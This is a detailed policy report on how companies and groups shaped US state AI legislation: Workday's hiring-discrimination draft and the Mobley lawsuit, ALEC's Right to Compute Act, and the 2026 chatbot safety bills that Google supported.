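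Outside researchers can find problems that individual applicants can't detect. LexisNexis describes a Stanford study of 4 million applications to 1,700 job postings at 150 employers, all screened by one hiring algorithm. About 26% of applications from Black candidates and about 15% of those from Asian candidates went to positions where the algorithm's results disadvantaged their group by the standards of federal employment law. An employer checking only its own postings might have missed how widespread the pattern was.

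Workday's draft also included no private right of action. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told The Record that most people expect to be able to sue over discrimination at work. Workday's spokesperson answered that California's bill put the attorney general and the Civil Rights Department in charge of enforcement. Critics replied that such offices lack the staff and often the expertise to police AI in every workplace in a state.

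AB 2930 would have let public officials seek $25,000 for each violation involving discrimination, after giving the company 45 days to correct it. The June version left rights under other laws intact, which qualifies Venzke's point. A rejected applicant could still have sued under ordinary discrimination law, but not over a missing notice or assessment. Those documents would also have been a likely source of evidence for a discrimination case.

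### *Mobley v. Workday*

One such case was already under way. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued Workday in February 2023. He said employers had rejected him for more than 100 jobs he applied for through its software, and that the software was more likely to reject applicants who were Black, disabled or over 40. Applicants usually sue the employer, but in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let Mobley's claims against Workday go ahead on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent.

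On May 16, 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard at this first step as a "low bar". In the second step, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the defendant typically asks the court to break up the group after the parties have exchanged evidence, and the court then looks more closely at whether the members' claims belong together.

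Workday has lost several attempts to narrow the case. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday's Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025) reports that in July 2025 Lin refused to exclude people who had applied through HiredScore, a screening tool that Workday acquired after Mobley sued. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that she later kept claims under California law in the case because Workday has its headquarters in the state.

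Workday and the plaintiffs have also argued over whether an appeals court should rule early on the age claim, according to Mealey's *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (2026). That claim relies on disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be unlawful if it harms a protected group more than others, even when nobody intended it to.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to deny the plaintiffs' request for wider classes, which would also cover race, sex and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the two filings. Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and said each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features and how to set them up. It also argued that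 there was no evidence its AI had scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000.

These are a defendant's arguments, and the court has not ruled on them. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates. The hearing is on March 9, 2027.

In the filings, Workday says applicants described the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. Workday uses this to argue that the software didn't cause the rejections. It also means that applicants can't tell from the result whether software scored them, which the notices in AB 2930 would have told them.

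Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyze age because the data the parties exchanged contain no ages. The April 2024 version of AB 2930 would have required each covered employer to analyze possible effects by age every year.

### How the bills failed

Microsoft and Workday initially supported AB 2930, and the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations opposed it. In a letter that Consumer Reports (2024) published, worker, consumer and civil rights groups told Bauer-Kahan that they would support the bill "if amended". Her April amendments met some of their requests. By July the bill's supporters included the advocacy group TechEquity and Legal Aid at Work, while Google and the American Council of Life Insurers opposed it.

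In Pluribus News' *Top tech firm pulls support for Calif. AI bill*, Morse said Workday was then moving from "endorse" to "support if amended" because of changes to the bill, and called the situation "disappointing". It is unclear from the article which change was decisive. The switch to "substantial factor" is an obvious candidate, but the June version also added longer notices and a duty to explain decisions.

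The state Senate later narrowed the bill to employment, and Bauer-Kahan withdrew it, according to Pluribus News' *Bauer-Kahan rolls out new AI discrimination bill in Calif*. LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* page shows it went to the inactive file on August 31, 2024. When she introduced a successor in 2025, she appeared with TechEquity and the Service Employees International Union and said this time she was working "in partnership with civil society".

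None of the other five bills became law either. Illinois instead added rules on AI in employment to its existing Human Rights Act. Workday kept making its case, and Laufer presented the company's recommendations in August 2024. In her slides, she recommended impact assessments, consistent rules across states and separate duties for developers and deployers. The slides didn't mention the controlling-factor test, but they were brief, so the omission may not reflect a change of policy.

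### Colorado, Connecticut and the wording that prevailed

In May 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state law against discrimination by AI. It covered systems that make a consequential decision or are a "substantial factor" in making one. Its definition of "substantial factor" included the words "capable of altering the outcome", which appeared in California's bill the following month. In other respects the law was closer to Workday's preferences, because it required impact assessments instead of independent audits and only the attorney general could enforce it.

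In 2025 legislators in at least 20 other states proposed bills modeled on Colorado's law, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. Many, including bills in Maryland and New Mexico, stalled after the technology industry opposed them, and Virginia's governor vetoed one that had passed. Pluribus News reported that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Workday were negotiating over such bills, while the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a campaign against regulating AI developers. Workday wanted a law on its own terms, so it also had opponents within the industry.

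Colorado's legislature postponed the start of the state's law to June 30, 2026, then replaced the law in May 2026, before it took effect. LexisNexis still lists Colorado among the states with laws on AI discrimination at work or on notice to applicants and employees.

Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed SB 5 on May 27, 2026. It covers software that employers use in hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal and similar decisions, and its main test is whether the software is a "substantial factor" in the decision. From October 1, 2027, employers must give people advance notice that identifies the tool and its trade name, explains its purpose, and states what data it uses and how it will assess them. If a ranking counts as a substantial factor, as it would under California's June definition, an employer that uses software to rank 1,000 applicants must notify all of them.

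SB 5 also provides that, from October 1, 2026, using AI is no defense to a discrimination claim, though a court or the state's human rights commission may take an employer's anti-bias testing into account. This gives employers a reason to test their tools.

Colorado, the first state to pass a general law, used the broader wording, "substantial factor", in its central definition. Connecticut did too, although Maroney's 2024 bill had matched Workday's draft. Workday got more of what it wanted on audits and enforcement, at least in the first version of Colorado's law. That doesn't show the company's influence, because other industry groups wanted similar terms.

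### Whether the draft made a difference

Workday is easier to connect to the 2024 bills than to any law. Maroney and Shavers both described the company's involvement, and Bauer-Kahan credited it with contributing in a press release. Pham and colleagues used software to check The Record's matches and largely confirmed them, although Connecticut's bill fell below their threshold for a match and one from Oklahoma met it.

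But Workday may not have invented the phrase that drew most of the criticism. AB 331 already contained "a controlling factor" on March 16, 2023, about a year before Workday's draft became public. *AB 331 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2023), an April analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, does not list Workday among the bill's supporters. Two months later, Workday praised AB 331 in a policy paper as "a promising benchmark" because of this test, and noted that New York City's law on hiring software took a similar approach.

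Workday could therefore have taken the phrase from California and carried it to other states, or it could have suggested the phrase to Bauer-Kahan privately before March 2023. The public record doesn't show which happened, because nobody outside the company knows when it wrote the draft. *CNTR AISLE Framework V1* (2025), a list of AI bills from Brown University's CNTR, dates the text to March 7, 2024, around the time The Record published its story. Pham and colleagues found similar language in bills from 2023 but could not say whether the draft had influenced those bills or the reverse.

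The changes between AB 331 and AB 2930 are better evidence of influence. AB 331 would have let people sue from 2026 and required companies to file their assessments with the state. AB 2930, which Workday helped develop, did neither when it reached its first committee. Both changes favored vendors, and the missing right to sue matched the Workday draft. But Bauer-Kahan may have made the changes to win over the 19 trade associations, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, that had opposed AB 331. If so, she didn't persuade the Chamber, which opposed the new bill as well.

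Fewer bills resembled Workday's draft in early 2025, and Pham and colleagues think the press coverage and the campaign against it may partly explain the drop. In 2026 the Communications Workers of America was still warning about "Workday Bills", listing them under "Bad Legislation" in a guide to model legislation (CWA, 2026).

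## ALEC's Right to Compute Act

Workday circulated its draft privately, and the public saw it only after reporters obtained a copy. ALEC posts its model bills on its website, where anyone can compare them with a bill in their own state. In 2025 ALEC added the Right to Compute Act, which would make it harder for state and local governments to restrict computers, software and data centers. Montana was the first state to pass such a law, and did so before ALEC had a model.

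### How ALEC makes a model bill

Nearly a third of American state legislators belong to ALEC, according to its *Position Statements* (2013, updated October 2026). After a legislator introduces a model, one of eleven task forces hears from experts, debates the text and votes. According to InfluenceWatch, a website from the conservative Capital Research Center, the private-sector members and the legislators vote separately, and a text must pass both votes. If so, companies can block a model but can't adopt one on their own. Once ALEC's board approves a model, the group publishes it, and it expires after ten years unless members renew it.

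By 2019 ALEC's private-sector members paid at least $12,000 to join, plus $5,000 for a seat on a task force. The Center for Public Integrity reported that ALEC at that time gave drafts only to members it trusted, and that in 2017 it kept an Arizona Republic reporter out of its task-force debates. ALEC has since become more open. It posts proposals before its meetings and takes down those that fail, according to a note on its draft *Digital Infrastructure & Ratepayer and Resource Protection Accord*.

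### Which technology companies belong

Many of the largest technology companies left ALEC in 2014 or earlier. Microsoft had belonged only to the Communications and Technology Task Force, which later approved the model AI policies, and it told reporters that it had left and stopped paying dues, according to Talking Points Memo's *Microsoft Ditches ALEC In Latest Blow To Conservative Group*. Over three days that September, Google, Yelp, Yahoo and Facebook announced that they had left or soon would. *Tech Companies Cut Ties with ALEC as Action on Climate Change Surges* (Meiksins, 2014) attributes their departures to ALEC's opposition to climate legislation, though not all of the companies publicly gave that reason. Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, said ALEC was "literally lying" about climate change. eBay left later that year (Seetharaman, *eBay joins other tech giants in dumping conservative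 lobbying group ALEC*). Amazon and Apple had already left, according to Sierra Club's *Why Lisa Cried When Eric Dumped ALEC* (2014).

Trade associations kept the industry represented at ALEC. NetChoice, whose members have included Google and Meta, joined ALEC's corporate advisory council in July 2014 (ALEC, 2014), two months before Google left ALEC. NetChoice's president, Steve DelBianco, later chaired the council. ALEC's *Private Enterprise Advisory Council* also lists the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade association, and a company called AquilaAI among the council's 2026 members. The council advises ALEC's board, so its membership doesn't show which companies sit on the technology task force or how they voted on the Right to Compute Act.

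### What a government would have to prove

Under ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*, any government action that restricts people's ability to privately own computing resources or use them for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The wording comes from constitutional law, where courts apply a similar test, called strict scrutiny, to laws that restrict speech because of its content. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) also interprets Montana's version as requiring strict scrutiny. MultiState tracks state legislation, and its parent company has a seat on ALEC's advisory council.

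Courts normally treat business regulation much more leniently. They ask whether a rule has some rational connection to a legitimate aim, and the company challenging it has to show that there is none.

Under the Act, the government would need an interest "of the highest order", and no less restrictive measure could be enough to achieve it. The rule also couldn't reach much further than the problem. The Act lists four examples of compelling interests:

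- making sure that critical infrastructure under AI control has a risk management policy
- addressing fraud and deception
- protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes
- preventing or stopping common-law nuisances from data centers

The list is open-ended, so a government could argue for other interests.

The act's definitions are broad. "Computational resources" include any tool, digital or analog, that helps people store or use information, so the term arguably covers a filing cabinet. "Government actions" include ordinances, permits, policies and tests, and the governments covered include counties, cities and towns.

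Suppose a company wants to build a large data center in a county where residents worry about noise and electricity bills. The commissioners are considering a nighttime noise limit, a cap on building size, and a one-year moratorium while they study the effects. Under the usual lenient test, they could defend all three with testimony from a public hearing and a plausible explanation, and the company would have to show that the rules were irrational.

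The noise limit would be the easiest to defend under the Act because loud noise is a classic nuisance, but the county would probably still need measurements from similar buildings. If it chose a limit of 50 decibels, it would have to explain why 55 wouldn't be strict enough, or why the company couldn't build a sound wall instead.

The size cap would be harder to defend if the county adopted it to protect electricity customers. Higher bills aren't a legal nuisance, which usually means an unreasonable interference with neighbors' use of their land or with a public right. The county would have to persuade a judge that affordable electricity is an interest of the highest order and that charging the data center more for its power wouldn't solve the problem.

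The moratorium would probably be the hardest to justify, because the county would be asking for time to collect evidence that the Act would require it to have already.

The Act doesn't explicitly state who has the burden of proof. The word "demonstrably" suggests that the government does, and courts place the burden there when they apply strict scrutiny. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026), a letter from ALEC's lobbying affiliate, describes the law as one that "flips that burden onto the government".

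The county's one argument against this reading would be that the company must first prove that the noise limit infringed a fundamental right. The key sentence describes restrictions on computing "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression", and a judge could read those words as a condition. But the Act's findings apply the test to "any restrictions" on lawful computing, which favors the company.

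A school board could more easily defend blocking a chatbot on school laptops than barring students from using it at home on their own phones. The Act protects private ownership and use, and the laptops are the board's own property.

### The dispute over local control

ALEC argues that existing laws already cover most of the harms people fear from AI, including fraud and discrimination. In its 2026 toolkit for state lawmakers, ALEC adds that broad rules with mandatory risk assessments cost small companies more than large ones, which can protect the biggest companies from competition. ALEC wants governments to identify a proven harm before they restrict a technology and denies that the Act is a "blank check for technology companies". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, hopes other states will copy Montana's law "to counter the fear-based narratives" about AI.

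These arguments are most persuasive when applied to individuals. Someone who runs an AI model on a home computer or encrypts their own files has little ability to fight an agency's rule, so it seems reasonable to ask the agency for a good justification.

Critics say the laws could mainly benefit large corporations by limiting how states and local governments can regulate AI projects. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* describes this criticism and notes that the bills appeared as companies were racing to build data centers. Local opposition has since grown. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a temporary moratorium on new data centers, citing their energy and water use, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026). A Montana county that wanted a similar moratorium would have to consider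 whether it could pass the test.

ALEC Action replies that the Act explicitly allows governments to address nuisances from data centers. That provision helps with noise, but not much with electricity costs. ALEC acknowledged the cost problem in 2026, when it approved an accord stating that other customers shouldn't have to pay for the electricity demand data centers create. The accord also opposes outright bans and moratoria. It is a statement of principles, so it wouldn't help a county defend a size cap in court.

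The Act would also restrict local governments more than the legislature that passed it. Its definition of government actions includes state laws, but a later legislature can usually repeal an ordinary statute or write an exception to it, which a county can't do. New Hampshire lawmakers considered a constitutional amendment creating a right to compute, which would have bound the legislature more firmly.

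ALEC also favors limiting local rules outside AI. At the 2025 meeting where members approved the Right to Compute Act, they approved a Private Property Restoration Act, which would subject local zoning and land-use rules to the strictest standard of judicial review. This makes it less likely that ALEC designed the computing bill only as a favor to technology companies, but it supports the critics' concern about local control.

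### Montana's law came first

Gizmodo points out that Montana's law is nearly identical to ALEC's model. Montana's law came first. Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator, introduced Senate Bill 212 in January 2025, and the governor signed it on April 16, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The bill passed the Senate 50–0 and the House 61–38, as PolicyRisk's *Montana SB 212* records. ALEC's members approved their model at a meeting in July, ALEC reported the following month.

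The wording supports the same conclusion, because ALEC's model contains the changes that Montana's legislators made to the bill between January and April. The table compares the bill as Zolnikov introduced it (Montana Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 212*, 2025), the final law (Montana Legislature, *Right to Compute Act*, 2025), and ALEC's text.

| | Montana bill, January 2025 | Montana law, April 2025 | ALEC model, July 2025 |
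|---|---|---|---|
| What can justify a restriction | A compelling interest in public health or safety | Any compelling government interest | Any compelling government interest |
| AI that controls critical infrastructure | The operator must be able to disable its control and return to human control | The operator must write a risk management policy | No duty |
| Whether "government actions" include fees | Yes | No | No |

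The toolkit also says Montana's law "helped inspire" the model. None of this shows whether anyone outside the legislature helped Zolnikov write the January bill. He had already sponsored a related law in 2023, which protected Bitcoin miners from "undue discrimination".

ALEC left out Montana's requirement for a risk management policy but kept such policies on its list of compelling interests. A state that copies the model could therefore require power companies to have one, but only by passing another law.

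Montana's own requirement may not cover much either. It applies to "critical" AI, which the law defines as a system that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one. Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination used the same terms, but Montana's law never defines a consequential decision. If a court read the phrase in its usual sense, as a decision about something like a job or a loan, the requirement might not cover a system that opens and closes refinery valves.

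### New Hampshire and other states

Keith Ammon, a New Hampshire state representative, publicly congratulated Montana in April 2025, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Montana Governor Signs Right to Compute Act into Law* (2025). He then sponsored a version for his own state, HB 1124. The bill's text, in New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Detail* (2026), has the same four compelling interests as ALEC's model and nearly the same definitions, but adds a right to privacy. It also rewrites the ambiguous sentence about fundamental rights so that no government entity may restrict lawful private computing unless it meets the test. A company therefore wouldn't need to prove a separate infringement first.

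A House committee approved the bill 15–0, and the full chamber passed it by voice vote on March 11, 2026. In April, ALEC Action urged the Senate Judiciary Committee to support it, writing that the bill built on ALEC's model. New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026) records that the committee instead voted 5–0 to send the bill to interim study and that the Senate agreed on May 14. The bill did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

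Gizmodo reported that lawmakers in Ohio and South Dakota were considering similar bills in early 2026 and that an Idaho bill had failed in committee. ALEC Action wrote in an April letter that New Hampshire would be only the second state to enact the right, so none of those bills had become law by then.

The *AI Policy Reform Playbook* from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, recommends both the Right to Compute Act and an Idaho proposal, Senate Bill 1067. The Idaho bill would have gone further by barring the state and its cities and counties from passing or applying laws that interfere with how people build, train or use AI.

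### The other models in the toolkit

ALEC published its toolkit of seven model policies in February 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026) describes the toolkit's approach as "light-touch" regulation. Besides the Right to Compute Act, the toolkit contains a tax bill, an anti-discrimination bill, two bills on deepfakes, a bill that creates a state AI office, and a 2023 resolution that favors markets and existing laws over new rules.

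The Technology-Neutral Anti-Discrimination Clarification Act confirms that illegal discrimination remains illegal when someone uses AI to do it. ALEC presents the bill as an alternative to Colorado's 2024 law. ALEC's 2025 summary, but not the toolkit's description, mentions a provision that would avoid making developers liable for others' conduct if they "neither intend nor knowingly facilitate" discrimination. The provision matters for cases like *Mobley v. Workday*, where the plaintiffs want to hold a software company responsible for hiring results without proving that it intended to discriminate. A state law couldn't remove their federal claims, but it could make a similar claim under that state's law harder to win.

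The two deepfake bills extend existing criminal laws to AI-generated child sexual abuse material and to intimate deepfakes distributed without consent. They are the least controversial part of the toolkit. At least 46 states have passed laws on one or both subjects since ALEC approved the models in 2023, though not necessarily using ALEC's text. Virginia had already passed a law on intimate deepfakes in 2019.

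The Model State Artificial Intelligence Act would create a temporary advisory office under the state attorney general to look for gaps in existing law and rules that hinder AI. The office could also temporarily exempt companies from some state rules while they tested new products under supervision. Utah set up a similar office in 2024, and its work on AI and mental health led to a consumer protection law the next year. Many AI bills also rely on the attorney general for enforcement, so the same department could exempt companies it is supposed to police.

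### A tax bill with a named author

Outside groups rarely say publicly that they wrote a model, but Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxing Bias* (2025) states that the alliance, an advocacy group that campaigns for lower taxes, drafted ALEC's model Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act, and that ALEC's public and private members voted to adopt it. The toolkit credits only the task force's members. The alliance's account is consistent with ALEC's rule that a legislator must introduce every model, because a legislator can introduce somebody else's text.

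Most of the bill requires equal treatment. For example, a state couldn't tax a chatbot subscription more heavily than a comparable software subscription. Supporters argue that singling out AI would distort the market and discourage investment. The provision on computing power is stricter, because it bans any tax "specifically" on the computing used to develop or run AI, with no comparison to other industries. The bill's definition of computing power mentions energy consumption, so it might also ban a special tax on the electricity that AI data centers use. That would remove one way for a state to recover the data centers' public costs, although a tax on all large electricity users would probably be allowed.

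The bill is less clear about local taxes. Its statement that cities and counties "shall not enact discriminatory taxes" on AI appears in the legislature's findings, which usually aren't binding, rather than in the list of prohibited taxes. No state had passed the bill when Americans for Prosperity published its playbook.

ALEC has continued to add model bills on AI. In August 2026, it announced an Artificial Intelligence Mental Health Transparency and Accountability Act, with disclosure requirements, a liability standard and a voluntary safe harbor that legally protects developers who follow certain practices. The announcement doesn't name the bill's author.

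## Google and the 2026 chatbot safety bills

ALEC's models ask states to hold back from regulating AI. Lawmakers in both parties, however, wanted to act quickly on chatbots that children use. By March 2026, Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) had counted 13 lawsuits, most of them from parents whose children had harmed themselves, or tried to, after conversations with chatbots. The forum was also tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, 53% of them from Democrats and 46% from Republicans. In January, Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots take on the personalities of characters, settled suits, and Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026). No company could expect to stop that many bills, so influencing their wording was probably a better use of its lobbyists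 than opposing them outright.

*Six states, one playbook*, a March article in the online AI publication Transformer, identified six of the bills as closely related: Arizona's HB 2311, Colorado's HB 1263, Georgia's SB 540, Hawaii's SB 3001, Idaho's SB 1297 and Nebraska's LB 1185. Such bills typically require a chatbot to remind users that it isn't human and to avoid encouraging suicidal thoughts, with extra rules for minors. The six also contained wording that narrowed which companies had to comply, when the rules for minors applied, and who could sue. Google had publicly supported three of them.

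### Where the text came from

Transformer treats the six bills as variations on Oregon's SB 1546, which passed in early March. Colorado's sponsors introduced HB 1263 on February 19, so they can't have copied the finished Oregon law, though they may have worked from Oregon's bill while it was pending.

The other candidate is California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. According to Governing, its main requirements are that chatbots remind minors every three hours that they aren't talking to a person, not show them sexually explicit images or tell them to engage in sexual acts, and direct users who mention suicide to a crisis service. Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Requirements for an Operator of a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026), the bill as introduced, contains some form of each requirement. Representative Sean Camacho, its lead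 sponsor in the House, told The Colorado Sun (2026) that it incorporated parts of other states' laws, and the newspaper named California, Maine and New York as states that already had such laws.

Other parts of Colorado's bill look more like Oregon's, such as its ban on chatbots giving minors points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep them talking. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the laws of 2025 largely lacked such rules and gave Oregon's bill as an example of the newer approach.

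The People-First Chatbot Bill, a model bill that three consumer groups on the opposing side published in January, forbids a company to use "any term, letter, or phrase" in a chatbot's advertising, interface or outputs that implies its answers are equivalent to a professional's. Colorado's bill had almost the same clause, listing the same four groups of professionals in the same order: health care, law, accounting and financial planning. Colorado's drafters may have copied the consumer groups, but both may have taken the clause from an earlier bill, since the consumer groups reused existing legislative language wherever they could.

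The definition of a chatbot came from yet another source. California's law covers systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs", according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025). Colorado's bill covered any AI system open to the public that "primarily simulates human conversation", whether or not it could meet social needs. In *Chatbot laws*, Eichen and Leong (2026) found the same broad approach in the laws that Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska eventually passed. Iowa wasn't among the six states in Transformer's article, so the wording had probably spread further than the article suggested.

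Colorado's HB 1263 therefore seems to draw on more than one earlier text. For the disputed clauses, the source matters less than it seems, because California and Oregon both let individuals sue, and Colorado's drafters left out that right whichever text they started from.

### Google's role in the bills

Transformer reported that Google had voiced support for the chatbot safety bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and that a Google representative suggested changes to the text of Hawaii's bill during a House hearing on March 18. Suggesting edits in a public hearing is ordinary lobbying, and anyone in the room could see that the edits came from Google.

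The article infers its larger claim, that someone coordinated the six bills, from their shared structure and the similar wording of the industry-friendly clauses they added to it. These similarities are reasonable evidence of a common source, since legislators in several states are unlikely to arrive at the same three changes independently, but they don't identify that source. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors answered Transformer's questions about who had written the clauses. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said technology lobbyists supply full bill texts and then use proxy groups to create the appearance of local support. The article's main evidence that this happened with these six bills was their resemblance.

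Koustubh Bagchi, a vice president of the Chamber of Progress, offered a different explanation. The trade group's members include Google and OpenAI. He said he hadn't seen any model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" as it worked with lawmakers on one provision after another. If so, the bills could have become similar without a template. Asking for the same edits in every state has much the same effect as handing out a finished draft, and leaves nothing as easy to leak as Workday's confidential document.

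Camacho, the sponsor of Colorado's bill, said that he and his colleagues had worked with technology companies on a bill the companies could reasonably implement. The Colorado Sun's article doesn't name the companies, and Google and Microsoft didn't respond to the newspaper. A few days after the bill was introduced, no company or organization had registered to lobby against it.

### Three clauses that limited the bills

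Colorado's bill exempted any chatbot that was "a feature within another software application" or website, as long as the larger product wasn't itself a chatbot service. Five of the six bills had this kind of exemption, including Hawaii's and Arizona's, but Georgia's did not. Transformer pointed out that the exemption could cover popular chatbots from companies such as Meta and Google. Under Colorado's bill, a company would not have to give reminders, limit sexual content or provide a crisis line referral to a teenager using its chatbot inside a social network. All of those duties would apply if the company offered the same chatbot as a separate app.

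Some exemptions are defensible. A definition as broad as Colorado's covers tutoring tools and customer-service chatbots as well as artificial companions, and few people think a bank's customer-service chatbot needs a suicide protocol. But Colorado's bill already exempted chatbots that deal with "a narrow and discrete topic", as well as products for businesses and researchers, so the bank's chatbot would have been exempt without the clause about features. That clause mattered mostly for general-purpose chatbots inside larger products.

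The second limit was on when a company owes a child extra protection. In Colorado, the rules for minors applied if the company "knows or has reasonable certainty" that the user is under 18. Hawaii's test was almost the same, "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty". Arizona's rules applied only to "an account holder who is a minor". Jai Jaisimha, a co-founder of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI safety rules, called provisions like these a "technical loophole", because a company can avoid its duties by not finding out how old its users are.

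Enforcement was the third. Colorado's bill treated violations as deceptive trade practices, which the attorney general could pursue at $1,000 each, and had no clause allowing families to sue. According to Transformer, all six bills limited victims' ability to take legal action, and the most restrictive left enforcement to the attorney general alone. Businesses have long argued that private suits encourage frivolous litigation. Jaisimha objected, as critics of California's hiring bill had, that attorneys general lack the staff, and added that they often have to ask for money. *Conversational AI Service Operator Requirements* (2026), Colorado Legislative Council Staff's final cost estimate for the law, partly supports him. It provides for no new money or employees, and the only new work it foresees for the attorney general's department is collecting and publishing companies' annual reports.

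### A 13-year-old without an account

Suppose a 13-year-old uses a chatbot's website on the family laptop without logging in. She mentions that she is in eighth grade, asks the chatbot to play her boyfriend, and some days later writes that she has thought about suicide.

Under Arizona's bill, the rules for minors wouldn't apply to a student without an account, even if she told the chatbot what grade she was in.

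Hawaii's bill and Colorado's original bill covered users without accounts, so the case would depend on whether the company was reasonably certain of her age. Her remark about eighth grade is a strong hint. The company could answer that adults often invent characters and that none of its staff had read the conversation. Colorado's bill didn't require it to look for hints, so a company that never checked conversations for signs of age would be safer from the attorney general than one that checked and sometimes misjudged a user's age.

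If the company wasn't reasonably certain that a user was a minor, Colorado's limits on romantic role-play wouldn't apply. The suicide rule would still apply because it covered users of every age, so the company would have to make reasonable efforts to refer the user to a crisis service. It wouldn't have that obligation if the user had found the chatbot inside a social network or a search page instead of on its own site.

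### The People-First Chatbot Bill

The rival model came from the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Fairplay, which campaigns on children's use of technology. Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) put their names and email addresses on *People-First Chatbot Bill* and offered to help lawmakers adapt it. More than 70 organizations endorsed the bill.

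Their bill treats chatbots as products. The maker of a phone charger that starts a fire can be liable even if it was careful, and a company would likewise be liable for any injury its chatbot caused a user, even if it had "exercised all reasonable care". The bill's definition of a chatbot covers anything that simulates conversation, with no exemption for features inside other products.

Most of the remaining text concerns data and disclosure:

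- Companies couldn't use conversations to choose or customize advertisements, and couldn't sell them.
- They couldn't train AI models on the conversations of anyone they knew or should have known was under 18. Adults would have to give consent.
- A notice that the user is talking to a chatbot would have to appear before its first answer, every hour after that, and whenever the user asked.
- Companies would have to assess their chatbots for risks every month, using measures that the attorney general would set, and publish safety information as often.

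Individuals could sue over violations of the privacy and disclosure rules. A court could award the greater of $5,000 or actual damages for each privacy violation. The attorney general, district attorneys and city governments could also bring cases.

This bill would avoid much of the argument about the 13-year-old's age, since most of its rules protect users of any age. Where age does matter, the test is whether the company "knows or should know" from objective circumstances that the user is a child, so her remark about eighth grade would count for much more. Unlike Colorado's bill, however, it doesn't specifically ban romantic role-play with minors or require companies to refer users to a crisis line. The consumer groups relied instead on the threat of liability and on whatever safety measures an attorney general might later require. They may have left out the specific rules deliberately,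 because they wrote the model bill to survive constitutional challenges, and rules about what a chatbot may say are more open to free-speech objections than rules about data.

The model's breadth is also a weakness. A small shop with a customer-service chatbot would count as a provider and have to assess the chatbot every month. Legislators who wanted to pass a bill in one session had an obvious reason to prefer one with exemptions.

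By early February, lawmakers in Arizona and Vermont had introduced bills based on the model, and its backers were talking to legislators in eight other states, according to Bloomberg Government. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists the states with such laws as of September 1. Of the ten states, only Oregon is on the list, for SB 1546.

Five of the states in Transformer's article passed chatbot safety laws. Hawaii's SB 3001 was already in effect by September. The laws in Colorado, Georgia, Idaho and Nebraska start in 2027, though Nebraska's passed under a different bill number from the one Google had supported. Arizona legislators had a choice between the two approaches and passed neither.

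Companies also had other ways to put their own draft rules before lawmakers and voters. In California, OpenAI and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media proposed a ballot initiative on chatbots and minors, which critics saw as a way to prevent stricter requirements.

### How Colorado changed its bill

HB 1263 is the best documented of the six, because the legislature published its drafts, amendments and votes. Its opponents were mostly parents and groups that represent them. Cynthia Montoya, whose daughter Juliana Peralta died by suicide at 13 in November 2023, testified against it in both chambers. Montoya says a chatbot sexually groomed Juliana before her death and did nothing when she shared suicidal thoughts. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1263* (2026), the record of the House hearing on March 26, lists the Colorado PTA and several health groups in support.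 Jaisimha also testified in favor, although he had criticized clauses of this kind to Transformer. The attorney general's department asked for changes.

No technology company is listed as a speaker in that record or in the Colorado General Assembly's record of the May 5 Senate hearing, although Transformer had described the industry as outspoken in its support.

The House rewrote much of the bill in April. It deleted the exemption for features inside other products and a clause that protected developers of AI systems from liability in some cases. The Colorado General Assembly's text of April 20 also required companies to use "commercially reasonable" or generally accepted methods to estimate users' ages, whether or not those users had accounts. It raised the penalty to $5,000 and counted every offending message as a separate violation. In the same rewrite, the House added exemptions for shopping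 assistants, video-game characters, hospitals, limited educational tools and theme parks.

The clause that matched the People-First bill became weaker. The revised version barred companies from "knowingly or recklessly" stating that a chatbot's answers were equivalent to a professional's, while the original had also barred them from implying it. Mental health professionals and dietitians replaced accountants and financial planners on the list of professions.

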